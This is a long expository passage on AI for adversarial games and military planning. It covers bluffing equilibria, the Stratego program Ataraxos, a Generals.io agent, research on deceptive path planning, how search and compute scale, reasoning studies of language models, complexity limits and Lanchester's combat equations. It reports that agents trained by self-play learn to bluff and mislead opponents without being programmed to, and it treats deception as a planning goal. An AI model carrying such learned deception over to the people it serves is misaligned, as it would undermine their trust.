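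Suppose the outpost, the garrison and the weak column are all worth the same. The payoffs then match those of the pot-sized bet, so one advance in three should be a feint and the garrison should stand half the time. If the commander never feints, every garrison escapes, because an advance always means that the strong column is coming. Feints win nothing on average by themselves, but they help the commander by making some garrisons stand against the strong column when they should have left.

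Even a defender who plays perfectly will sometimes abandon the outpost to a handful of men and sometimes lose a garrison to the strong column. Neither result shows that he made a mistake, so it is hard to judge a commander from one battle. The calculation also assumes that both sides know the stakes and how often the strong column is available. If the defender had a scout who could count the men on the road, bluffing would no longer work.

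### Why looking ahead is harder

A chess program can start its lookahead search from the position on the board, because the best next move doesn't depend on how the pieces got there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the right move in games like chess and Go is, in principle, simply the one that leads to the most valuable position. When information is hidden, the value of a move also depends on how the players acted earlier and how they would have acted if their private information had been different, because that determines what each can infer about the other.

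One shortcut is to fill in the hidden cards at random, work out the best play as if they were face up, and repeat this many times. This fails in the betting game because it assumes the second player can see cards that are actually hidden. A player who could see them would fold against a strong hand and call against a weak one, so every bluff would lose 1. A program that planned this way would therefore never bluff, and would get 0.5 instead of 0.75.

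### Considering every possible hand

The poker programs of the 2010s avoided this error by planning for all possible hands together. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built two of the best known, Libratus and Pluribus. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus did the same at six-player tables in 2019. Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then worked out a finer strategy for the rest of each hand during play.

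That second computation starts from the shared cards and the betting, which everyone at the table has seen. Each player also has two private cards, and there are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible pairs. The program gives each pair a probability, which rises if a player would often have bet this way with that pair and falls if he would usually have folded it. The program then solves the rest of the hand for all the pairs at once. It decides what it would do with pairs it doesn't have, because otherwise it could not calculate what its bets would reveal about the pair it does have.

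Sokota and colleagues point out that the computation this approach requires grows with the number of possible holdings. A list of 1,326 is easy to handle, but in Stratego, a board game of hidden armies, each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways. A computer that checked a billion arrangements per second would need about two million times the age of the universe to check them all. Battles reveal pieces as the game goes on, but players have to make their opening moves before any battles have taken place.

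### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. The opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and usually the lower-ranked one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy's Flag. A player can bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong, and an opponent who attacks it to find out may lose something valuable or reveal a piece of his own.

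DeepMind's program DeepNash played well in 2022, but it did almost no lookahead search, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship. Sokota and colleagues first described their program, Ataraxos, in November 2025. Ataraxos has three learned parts and combines two of them in a search before each move.

A setup network places the 40 pieces. A move network then gives a probability for every legal move and predicts whether the player will win, lose or draw. Both learn from scratch by policy-gradient self-play.

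Plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies. The team reduced this cycling with a penalty that pulls the networks towards random play. Early in training, the penalty is strong and each update can change the strategy a lot. The penalty and the maximum size of the updates then shrink together. When the team weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable and often easy to exploit. It also had little capacity left to learn.

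The third part is a belief network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. It learns from self-play games, where the training data includes the identity of every piece. It predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, so it can produce a complete and plausible enemy army. The program can then sample likely arrangements instead of listing all 10<sup>33</sup>, which would be impossible.

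At each turn, Ataraxos goes through four steps:

1. The belief network generates a collection of possible enemy armies that fit what has happened so far.
2. For each move under consideration, the program plays the game forward from these guesses, up to 40 moves deep, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. The program averages the move network's predictions for the positions it reaches. This gives an estimated value for each move.
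4. It shifts probability towards the moves with higher values, as if this were one more training update for this position alone, and then picks a move at random with the new probabilities.

The first step resembles the shortcut that fails in poker, except that the simulated opponent cannot see hidden information when the program plays the game forward. The move network chooses each side's moves using only what that side could know, and it has already learned to hide information and to bluff.

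The fourth step must change the move network's probabilities only slightly. Sokota and colleagues tested a version without this limit, which could depart from those probabilities as far as its estimates suggested. Its Elo rating, where higher means stronger, fell to 1,733, compared with 2,218 for the full method and 2,095 for the move network with no search. The unrestricted search had tailored its moves to the habits of its own simulated opponent, and these moves failed against other players. Accurate beliefs mattered less than the limit. When the team replaced the learned beliefs with ones that would fit an opponent moving at random, the rating was 2,148, still above that of the network alone.

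### Ataraxos against people

The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 4,000 such series. Sokota and colleagues warn that the games were not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

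Niemeijer could learn from each game, so the games were not independent. The team told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, spread the series over three weeks to give him time to prepare, and paid him extra for each win or draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered these conditions a large handicap for the program, but an equilibrium strategy should be able to withstand them. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

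These results are strong evidence that the program is better than people at Stratego. As with the Generals.io agent, its exploitability remains unknown, and 20 games gave Niemeijer few chances to find and use a weakness. He played two longer series in Barrage, a variant with 8 pieces a side and more bluffing. In the first 50 games, he lost to the move network without search by 21 wins to 26, with 3 draws. In a second series of 50, he lost to the full program by 14 to 31, with 5 draws, although he had already had 50 games to study its setups and style.

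Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces hard to identify from their movements and its setups less regular than those of human players. It surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two times in three. If it always did so, an opponent who found a cluster of Bombs would know where the Flag was. They said it uses some common bluffs sparingly but also tries bluffs that people consider far too risky. It seemed unnaturally lucky to them, as if its gambles always succeeded. These are impressions, and the team did not count bluffs or check whether their frequencies fit any calculation like the one for the pot-sized bet.

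### Fog of war and simultaneous moves

The Generals.io agent mentioned earlier, which also learned by playing against its current self, faces a different kind of hidden information. Players see only the squares they own and those next to them. The rest of the map is hidden under the "fog of war". Both sides move at the same time, every half second, so neither knows what the other is about to do. A player wins by finding and capturing the enemy's base, called the general.

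A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops. If the enemy's army grows while his land does not, he may be gathering a force for an attack. Straka and colleagues feed the agent the recent history of these totals along with a record of what it has seen on the map. A single network turns these observations directly into a move, without the separate belief network and search that Ataraxos uses. The agent's reward in training depended only on whether it won or lost.

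It appears to have learned to estimate the enemy's position anyway. The team examined a component of the network that weighs different parts of the map, and compared the part it weighted most heavily with the enemy general's true location. Before the two sides met, the match was poor. After they had met, but before the general was visible, the highest weight fell on the right block of nine squares 32 per cent of the time and on that block or a neighbouring one 79 per cent of the time. Random guesses would have scored 1.6 and 12 per cent. Straka and colleagues caution that this does not prove the component influences the agent's moves.

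The agent's scores of 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest human players are less lopsided than the Stratego result, but they come from more games. The second score is less conclusive than the first, because two equal players would produce a result at least that favourable to the agent about 3 times in 100. Because both sides must act every half second, some of the agent's advantage may come from steady attention rather than better judgement about what lies in the fog.

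Straka and colleagues describe feints as a natural part of Generals.io, where a player can threaten one flank and send the real attack around the other. The agent's record shows that it copes well in a game where people deceive each other, but the researchers did not measure how often it feints, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from deceiving opponents.

### Deception as a by-product and deception as a goal

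Nobody programmed Ataraxos to deceive. Its belief network estimates what the opponent has, and no part of the program tracks what the opponent believes about Ataraxos. It bluffs because bluffing helped it win games in training. Leaving deception out of an agent's objective therefore does not stop the agent from learning it. An agent that learns to win against opponents who cannot see everything will probably learn to mislead them wherever that helps it win.

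Research on deceptive path planning often starts with the beliefs of an observer who is trying to guess which of several possible goals an agent is travelling to. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common model of these beliefs, in which a goal becomes less probable as the path becomes a worse way of getting there. The goal's probability is proportional to its prior probability times e<sup>−*d*</sup>, where *d* is the length of the detour so far. If two goals start out equally likely and the path is direct for one but a detour of 2 for the other, the observer gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or 0.88.

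An agent that knows this formula can plan against it by heading for a false goal first, which researchers call exaggeration, or by keeping to a path that would suit several goals, which they call ambiguity. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) proposes a planner that looks a few steps ahead, scores each possible stretch of path on progress and deception, and picks one at random, with higher-scoring stretches more likely to be chosen. The user sets the weight given to deception. The observer in this work only watches, and expects the agent to take the best route.

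Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, object that such planners try to change the observer's beliefs but ignore how those beliefs will affect what the observer does. If a confused observer would have done the same thing anyway, the agent has taken a longer route for no benefit. They instead model the situation as a game in which an attacker heads for one of two goals and, at every step, a defender chooses which goal to add resources to. The attacker wants as few resources as possible on his true goal.

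At equilibrium, the attacker sometimes takes a longer route to hide his destination. This only helps an attacker bound for the goal the defender thought less likely, because the defender can't tell him from one bound for the likelier goal. An attacker bound for the likelier goal does no better than if the defender knew his destination. Similarly, in the betting game, a player earns nothing with weak hands but profits with strong ones because the opponent can't tell which he holds.

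In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) let the defender deceive the attacker instead. They call the result purposeful deception, in contrast to "deception for the sake of deception", which tries to maximise a separate score for misleading the other side. In their example, a defender has two assets on a small grid, and only he knows which is real. The attacker starts by believing that asset 0 is real with probability 0.2 and asset 1 with probability 0.8. At each step the attacker moves, and the defender visibly adds one unit of protection to one asset. The defender gains 1 for every unit he puts on the real asset and loses 25 if the attacker reaches it.

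If asset 0 is real, the defender's equilibrium strategy protects it on the first step with probability 0.71. If asset 1 is real, he still protects asset 0, as a decoy, with probability 0.16. When the attacker sees protection go to asset 0, he can update his belief that it is the real one:

(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 0.53

From then on, the defender keeps protecting asset 0 in either case, so his actions reveal nothing more. When the attacker reaches a fork between the assets, the defender's expected score is about −9.6 whichever way the attacker turns. Like the second poker player facing a bet, the attacker has two equally good options. Over the whole game the defender averages −16.68, which is 19 per cent better than the −20.6 he would average if the attacker knew which asset was real.

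A deceiver doesn't always do best by making every possibility equally likely in the observer's mind. *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) gives an example in which a traveller crosses a road network while an adversary raises the cost of some roads. The traveller doesn't know which of two sets of roads the adversary can affect, and initially puts the odds at 80 to 20. At equilibrium, the adversary acts the same way in both cases for as long as it matters, even though this means giving up an immediate gain in one of them. The traveller's belief therefore stays at 80 to 20 instead of moving towards 50 to 50. That is enough uncertainty to make the traveller choose a cautious route with an expected cost of 17, because the alternative has an expected cost of 45.8.

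When only the traveller knows which of two goals he is heading for, he sometimes disguises it by starting along the route to the other goal instead of taking his own best route. A traveller bound for the first goal does this 11 per cent of the time, and one bound for the second does it 81 per cent of the time. This cuts the expected cost from 19.6 to 14.51.

The two secrets can also offset each other. Averaged over all possible types, the journey's cost is 18.76 if neither side has a secret, 14.7 if only the traveller has one, and 20.3 if only the adversary does. If both have secrets, the cost is 18.41, close to the figure when neither does. Each side must then put some effort into guarding against the other's deception, and has less freedom to deceive.

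### Observers who learn

A deceptive route may also become less effective with repeated use. Cao and colleagues had an agent make 400 journeys across grid maps with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network that predicted the goal from roughly the first half of each path and was then given the right answer. A planner that kept using much the same ambiguous route did well at first, because the observer had been trained only on honest paths. Over later journeys, the observer learned to recognise the route and identified the goal early.

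Adjusting the route after every journey helped, but the agent was always responding to the observer's previous guess and fell further behind. Cao and colleagues' own method also adjusts the agent's starting strategy every two journeys, taking the observer's learning into account. It kept the observer's confidence in the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. In a further test, a pursuer headed for the goal the observer thought most likely. As the observer improved, the pursuer caught agents of every kind more often, and the new method slowed this increase but did not prevent it. The agent was also told after each journey exactly how probable the observer had thought each goal, which few real deceivers would learn.

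An equilibrium strategy would not lose its effectiveness like this, because it has the same guarantee as the courier's coin toss, but it is hard to compute. Pan and colleagues solve their game exactly with a linear program, but the program grows exponentially with the number of steps, and their example has a four-by-four grid and at most ten steps. Cao and colleagues worked with grids of up to 100 by 100, where they had to rely on learning and could not offer that guarantee. Ataraxos shows that self-play can produce effective deception in games far too large to solve exactly, but its training took 163 million practice games.

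### What these games leave out

Those practice games need a fast and accurate simulator. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build one. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 real games, and it matched the official game on every square at every turn, but there is nothing comparable to check a simulated war against.

The belief network also depends on the simulator because it learns to guess hidden pieces from a training program that can always reveal them. An intelligence service seldom finds out exactly what an enemy was hiding, and certainly not millions of times. The rules of the game also give the network a great deal of information. Every Stratego army has the same 40 pieces, so identifying one narrows down the rest, and the scoreboard in Generals.io always shows the enemy's true strength. A real enemy may have weapons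 that nobody on the other side has thought of.

The rules of poker also ensure that players see every bet. But an enemy headquarters may miss a feint, misread it or hear of it too late, and a feint that nobody notices wastes the troops who carry it out.

Nearly all of these contests have two sides. Generals.io allows several rivals at once, but the agent was trained and tested only one-on-one. Pluribus won at six-player poker, but poker forbids players to team up. Without such a rule, two opponents could combine against a third, as in the three-player coin game.

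## Computing power: what it buys and where it stops helping

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent both learned by self-play, but Ataraxos needs far more computing power during a game. It searches before every move, which takes about 1.26 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The Generals.io agent does no search, and a laptop can run it at the game's pace of two moves a second.

An agent can use computing power for training, lookahead search or simulation. Training can run for months before a conflict starts and can improve the agent's play in every situation it may meet. Search runs at the moment of decision, improves only that decision and has to finish before the opponent acts. Both rely constantly on simulation, so a slow simulator limits both.

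### The arithmetic of lookahead

Classic chess programs combined search with an evaluation function, which scores each position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and notes that Deep Blue still used it when it beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Such a program lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores the final positions and works backwards. On the opponent's turns, it assumes the reply that is worst for the program, and on its own turns, it chooses the best move. This procedure, called minimax, applies the worst-case rule from the convoy table at every turn.

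The number of positions to score grows exponentially with the number of moves a program looks ahead. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking 8 moves ahead (four by each side) means scoring 30<sup>8</sup>, or about 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup>, positions. A computer that scored a billion positions per second would need about 11 minutes to do this, and almost a week to look 10 moves ahead.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as a full search with much less work. Suppose a program is comparing two moves and has found that the opponent's best reply to the first leaves a position worth 3. The first reply it examines to the second move leaves a position worth 2. The opponent may have an even better reply, but the second move is already worse than the first, so the program can skip the remaining replies and everything that would follow from them.

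Pruning works best when the program examines the best move first in every position. According to Plaat, the program must then score *w*<sup>*d*/2</sup> + *w*<sup>*d*/2</sup> − 1 final positions for *w* moves per position and an even depth *d*. For 30 moves and a depth of 8, that is 810,000 + 810,000 − 1, or about 1.6 million. People often use the square root of the full count, 810,000, as a rougher estimate. By either figure, pruning speeds up the search as much as a computer several hundred thousand times faster would.

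Pruning saves nothing if the program examines the worst moves first. Chess programs therefore search one move deep, then two, then three, using the results of each search to order the moves for the next. The shallow searches take little computation compared with the last one. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move examined is the best in more than 90 per cent of positions.

Even with ideal pruning, extra hardware adds little search depth. Searching one move further takes 30 times the computation without pruning and about 5.5 times with it. Doubling the computation therefore adds about 0.2 of a move (log 2 / log 30) without pruning and 0.4 with it. A computer a thousand times faster searches two moves further, or four with pruning.

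### Learned evaluation and selective search

Minimax never worked well in Go. A player has 361 possible first moves, and nobody could write a reliable evaluation function for the positions that follow. In 2006, researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of listing them all, and samples the promising ones most often. Go programs improved but stayed well below the top professionals. DeepMind's AlphaGo then combined this search with neural networks trained to evaluate positions, and beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

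Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a recent chess program built in the same way. Its network gives every legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game from the current position. The search starts from that position and repeatedly follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not seen before. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses this value to update its estimates for all the moves that led there. At each step along the way, the program follows the move with the highest value of

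*Q* + 1.5 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and *P* is the probability the network gave it. *N* is the number of times the search has visited the current position, and *n* is the number of times it has tried the move there. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.

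Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 to capturing a pawn and 0.2 to a quiet defensive move. The search tries the capture first but finds a dangerous reply. After 100 visits, it has tried the capture 80 times with an average result of 0.1 and the quiet move 20 times with an average of 0.3. The capture now scores 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 10/81 = 0.25, and the quiet move scores 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 10/21 = 0.44, so the search visits the quiet move next.

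Training then teaches the network to predict how often the search tried each move. A better network guides the next search to better moves, which become better training data.

Braun measured how much search adds to the finished network by playing it against Stockfish, a leading chess engine that examines many more positions but spends less computation on each. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. They come from matches between programs, so they are not comparable with human chess ratings.

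| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Stockfish positions per move | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | 1,000 | 44% |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 10,000 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 50,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 100,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 200,000 | 53% |

The first hundred searches add almost 800 points, while the last 90,000 add 137, enough to score about 69 per cent against the weaker version. Some of this flattening may have occurred because the program followed several lines at once at the two largest settings, which is faster but can make the search less accurate.

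The table also shows how much search a learned evaluation can replace. Without any search, the network nearly matches Stockfish at 1,000 positions per move. At the bottom of the table, Stockfish needs only about twice as many positions as Braun's program. The learned evaluation seems to replace a lot of shallow search but much less deep search.

Search is also a poor substitute for a good network. Braun trained a small network to imitate one 13 times its size. When each ran 64 searches, the small network was 291 points weaker. In the time the larger network took to run 64 searches, the small one could run 186, but it was still 166 points weaker. It needed 850 searches to match the larger one.

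### Scaling laws in games

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small experiments, that predicts how performance will change with more computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) produced an early one for games with opponents. He chose Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because changing the board's size is an easy way to vary the difficulty. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then played saved versions of them against one another.

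Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of its games. Jones points out that a very simple contest gives the same figure, though he says the match may be a coincidence. In this contest, each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws *n* numbers and the other *m*, each of the *n* + *m* numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is 2/3 when it draws twice as many.

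Jones also compared training with search. On the 9-by-9 board, an agent trained with ten times the computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. He had expected search to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His later explanation was that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. An agent is trained once but searches at every move, so if the same trade-off holds elsewhere, a side that spends longer training its agent can make decisions faster.

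The gains stopped when an agent reached perfect play. On the 9-by-9 board, this took less than three hours of training on one GPU. Chess programs probably still fall short of perfect play, but they have long been strong enough to win nearly every game against a human. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion at chess. More computation still helps one chess program against another, but it can hardly improve a program's results against people.

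Later studies found similar patterns in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), by Neumann and Gros, showed that strength at Connect Four and Pentago also rises steadily with training computation and network size. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examined two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, neither of which involves an opponent that is also learning. It fitted scaling laws and used them to predict the results of training runs up to a hundred times larger. Elo ratings were much more predictable than average game scores. But in Craftax the best network size did not rise steadily with computation, so a developer with a good formula for performance may still not know what size of network to build.

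In games with hidden information, search seems to reach its limits sooner. Sokota and colleagues found that Ataraxos takes about 0.004 seconds to choose a move without search. A light search takes 0.26 seconds and adds 74 Elo points, and the full search takes 1.26 seconds and adds 123. The full search therefore uses roughly 300 times as much computation per move to raise the expected score against the version without search from 50 to about 67 per cent.

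That comparison needs some care, because luck and randomised play compress Elo differences in Stratego. Sokota and colleagues also argue that more time would not help indefinitely, because their search imitates a single step of training and can therefore improve play only so much. They suggest that a different kind of search might make use of unlimited computation.

### Language models that reason longer

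A language model can also use more computation on a decision by writing out more reasoning before it answers. The amount of reasoning is usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. Recent experiments on whether extra reasoning improves decisions have had mixed results.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested two small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of optimal moves from 73 to 88 per cent for GPT-5 nano and from 76 to 92 per cent for GPT-5 mini, while the number of tokens per move rose about sevenfold and fivefold respectively. A minimax program plays the game perfectly and needs to consider at most 9! = 362,880 orders of filling the board. An agent that can write and run code would do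 better to use such a program than to reason about the game in words.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how language models use extra reasoning. They ran a four-in-a-row tournament on a 4-by-9 board and turned the written reasoning of 14 models into search trees of every move and reply each model mentioned. Models with larger trees won more often. One model played at two effort levels and did better at the higher one, which suggests that the extra reasoning itself helps.

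The models looked ahead less than two moves on average, while earlier research estimated four to six for human players. Models that considered more first moves tended to win more, and once the analysis accounted for this, how far they looked ahead did not help explain their results. Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each choice from the tree of moves in the model's reasoning. For every model, their predictions were more accurate when they ignored everything beyond the first move. The models wrote out longer lines of play, but their choices mostly did not reflect them. The study could only cover models that reveal their full reasoning, which excludes the leading commercial ones, and written reasoning may not record everything that determines a model's choice.

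Longer reasoning may help even less with judging what other people believe, which matters against an opponent who bluffs. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories in which characters hold different beliefs about the same facts. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT models barely changed their accuracy. One open model did better when the experimenters cut its reasoning off at 1,500 tokens than when it reasoned freely or not at all.

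On long tasks, the gains continue but shrink. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens each on optimisation problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code. They compared the agents' progress with that from making many independent attempts and keeping the best. Repeated attempts gain exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in their number, whatever the problem, by the same argument as in Jones's contest of random numbers.

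At first, the agents often improved faster than the 400-point line, because they could build on their earlier work. Later their progress fell below it, so starting afresh would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a result 264 points better than one long session and 355 points better than ten short ones. According to records of past programming contests, the best human contestants kept improving for days, and on one problem the top ten overtook the agents. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and none of the problems had an opponent, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent given ten times as long to plan will produce a much better plan.

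### Hardware and algorithms

The two superhuman war-game agents were cheap to train. Sokota and colleagues trained the networks that play Stratego on 16 GPUs for a week and the belief network on four GPUs for four days, which would cost less than $8,000 in total at 2025 prices. They estimate that training DeepMind's DeepNash, which did not reach the level of the top human players, would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at the same prices.

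Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost roughly 500 times as much to train as Ataraxos. DeepNash played about 5.5 billion training games and Ataraxos about 163 million, so a factor of about 30 comes from learning more from each game. The remaining factor of about 17 comes from a lower cost per game, because of newer chips, a faster simulator and other software improvements. Better algorithms therefore account for much of the saving, though nobody has isolated their exact contribution.

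The estimate for DeepNash relies on one developer's memory of how long training took. Both figures cover only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments. Only a team that copies a published method can avoid most of those other costs.

The Generals.io agent trained for seven days on four GPUs. Straka and colleagues report that their simulator reaches 42.8 million turns per second on one GPU, about 4,900 times the best speed of its predecessor, which ran on an ordinary processor. The new simulator is 78 times faster when both run on the same processor. Moving to the GPU, which the old simulator could not use, makes it about 63 times faster again.

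They also saved computation by training only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. Many of the other moves came from games in which one side was already almost certain to win, so they taught the network little. With this filter, the agent completed twice as many rounds of training in a day. In another experiment, they gave some agents extra rewards based on human knowledge of the game. These agents led those without the rewards by 150 Elo points after one day but by only 90 after two, as more computation gradually made up for the missing knowledge.

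Self-play needs a fast simulator because it runs through so many moves. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion moves, which would take less than six hours to simulate at its developers' target speed of 10 million moves per second. A detailed combat simulation that took one second per step would need about 6,600 years on one machine for the same number of steps. Thousands of machines could shorten that to a few years, or a planner could use a simpler simulation that leaves more out.

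These cases suggest that strong play depends less on a large computing budget than it seemed to when DeepNash appeared. A university group can now do what a leading company could not do in 2022. But once somebody publishes a more efficient method, both sides can use it. If two opponents use the same algorithm, the one with more computation should still have an advantage. In Hex, twice the computation was enough to win two games in three. Hardware therefore matters most when the sides are otherwise evenly matched, and an algorithm that only one side has can outweigh a very large difference in hardware.

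### What no amount of hardware can guarantee

Some limits have been proved mathematically. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved one for generalised chess, which is played on a board of any size, with more pieces on larger boards. They showed that any possible algorithm that can always tell which side wins must, for some positions, take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. The theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary chess, which has only one board size and a finite, though enormous, number of positions.

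Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the whole payoff table is available. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games in time that grows moderately with the size of the table. When the players' payoffs are not opposed, computing a Nash equilibrium (the kind used throughout these sections) is PPAD-complete. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved this for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players in 2006.

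A problem in the class PPAD is like a search through a huge building in which no room has more than two doors. A visitor starts in a room with one door. Another room must also have only one door, since the route has to end somewhere, but the visitor may have to walk through an exponential number of rooms to reach it. An equilibrium always exists for a similar reason, and a problem is PPAD-complete if it is as hard as any search of this kind. Most researchers believe that no fast general method exists, but unlike the result for chess, this is not proven.

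Team games with hidden information can be harder still. Gary Peterson and John Reif showed in 1979 that some are undecidable, which means that no program can always work out whether a team has a winning strategy, however long it runs. In these games, team-mates know different things and cannot communicate, and play may go on indefinitely. The opponent can question team-mates separately and make each recite the steps of a long computation. The team wins only if the answers stay consistent, so working out whether it can win means working out what an arbitrary computer program will eventually do. Alan Turing had proved that no program can do that in every case. A fixed limit on the number of moves makes such games solvable in principle, though solving them may still take far too long.

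This last result has a military parallel, since units that lose contact with headquarters are team-mates with different information. Real operations end, so planning them is not strictly undecidable, but coordinating such units perfectly is harder than commanding them from one place with full communications.

None of this has prevented superhuman play, because the theorems concern programs that must be right in every case, including the hardest. A player only has to do better than the opponent, who faces the same difficulties. In Hex, Jones found that each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. If that continued up to a 19-by-19 board, the three hours of training for the 9-by-9 board would become nearly 100,000 years. This is a long extrapolation, but perfect play on large boards is clearly out of reach. Jones notes that programs nevertheless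 surpassed human players on large boards in 2020.

The theorems rule out a general method that takes the rules of any conflict and quickly returns the best possible plan. They also make it unlikely that an agent could prove its strategy safe in a contest as complicated as a war, since measuring exploitability is already impractical for Stratego. More hardware allows a longer search for weaknesses, but failing to find any does not prove that the strategy has none.

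## Mathematical models of combat

An agent planning a real fight needs a model to estimate the losses on each side, because no rules determine the result as they do in a board game. The best-known models go back to 1914, when the English engineer Frederick Lanchester tried to show mathematically why a commander should concentrate his forces. Many combat simulations still use equations like his. An agent would also need models for sharing out scarce defences, finding a hidden opponent and catching one that runs away.

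### Lanchester's square law

Suppose two forces of *x* and *y* soldiers shoot at each other, and every soldier can see and aim at an enemy. Each soldier in the second force puts *a* enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier in the first puts *b* out of action. The numbers then change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = −*a* *y* and d*y*/d*t* = −*b* *x*

Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how effective they are. Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 750, and each side's effectiveness (*a* and *b*) is 0.1. In the first hour the larger force loses about 75 soldiers and the smaller about 100, which leaves 925 and 650. After the second hour, about 860 and 558 remain. The larger force's numerical advantage has grown from 1.33 to 1, to 1.54 to 1, and it keeps growing as the fight goes on.

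Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives d*x*/d*y* = *a* *y* / (*b* *x*), or *b* *x* d*x* = *a* *y* d*y*. Integrating both sides shows that

*b* *x*² − *a* *y*² = constant

A force's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. If the two sides in the example are equally effective, the constant is 1,000² − 750² = 437,500. Once the smaller force is destroyed, *x*² equals 437,500, so the larger force has about 661 of its 1,000 soldiers left. It has lost about 339 soldiers and destroyed 750.

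The result changes if the 750 can fight the 1,000 in two separate groups of 500. The smaller army has √(750² − 500²) = 559 soldiers left after the first fight and √(559² − 500²) = 250 after the second. It wins because the divided army's total strength is only 500² + 500² = 500,000, compared with 750² = 562,500 for the smaller army.

Under the square law, quality is also a poor substitute for numbers. A force outnumbered 3 to 1 has to be nine times as effective, soldier for soldier, to fight on equal terms. In Lanchester's own example, which Thayer Watkins works through, each machine gunner is as effective as 16 riflemen. Replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 1,000/√16 = 250 machine gunners, not 1,000/16, or about 63.

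### The linear and logarithmic laws

Lanchester did not think the square law covered all fighting. In ancient battles, as he saw them, soldiers fought a series of duels, and extra men at the back had nobody to fight. Troops who fire into an area without seeing individual targets are in a similar position, because they hit more people when the area holds more people. Each side's losses are then proportional to both forces' numbers:

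d*x*/d*t* = −*a* *x* *y* and d*y*/d*t* = −*b* *x* *y*

Dividing these equations shows that *b* *x* − *a* *y* stays constant, which is the linear law. At equal quality, 1,000 soldiers beat 750 and have 250 left, and a force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs only three times the effectiveness per soldier to match its opponent. Fighting the 1,000 in two groups of 500 no longer helps the 750, because they would have 250 left after the first group and would lose to the second.

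Later researchers added a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) suggests that this law could describe a force that loses most of its people to disease or desertion.

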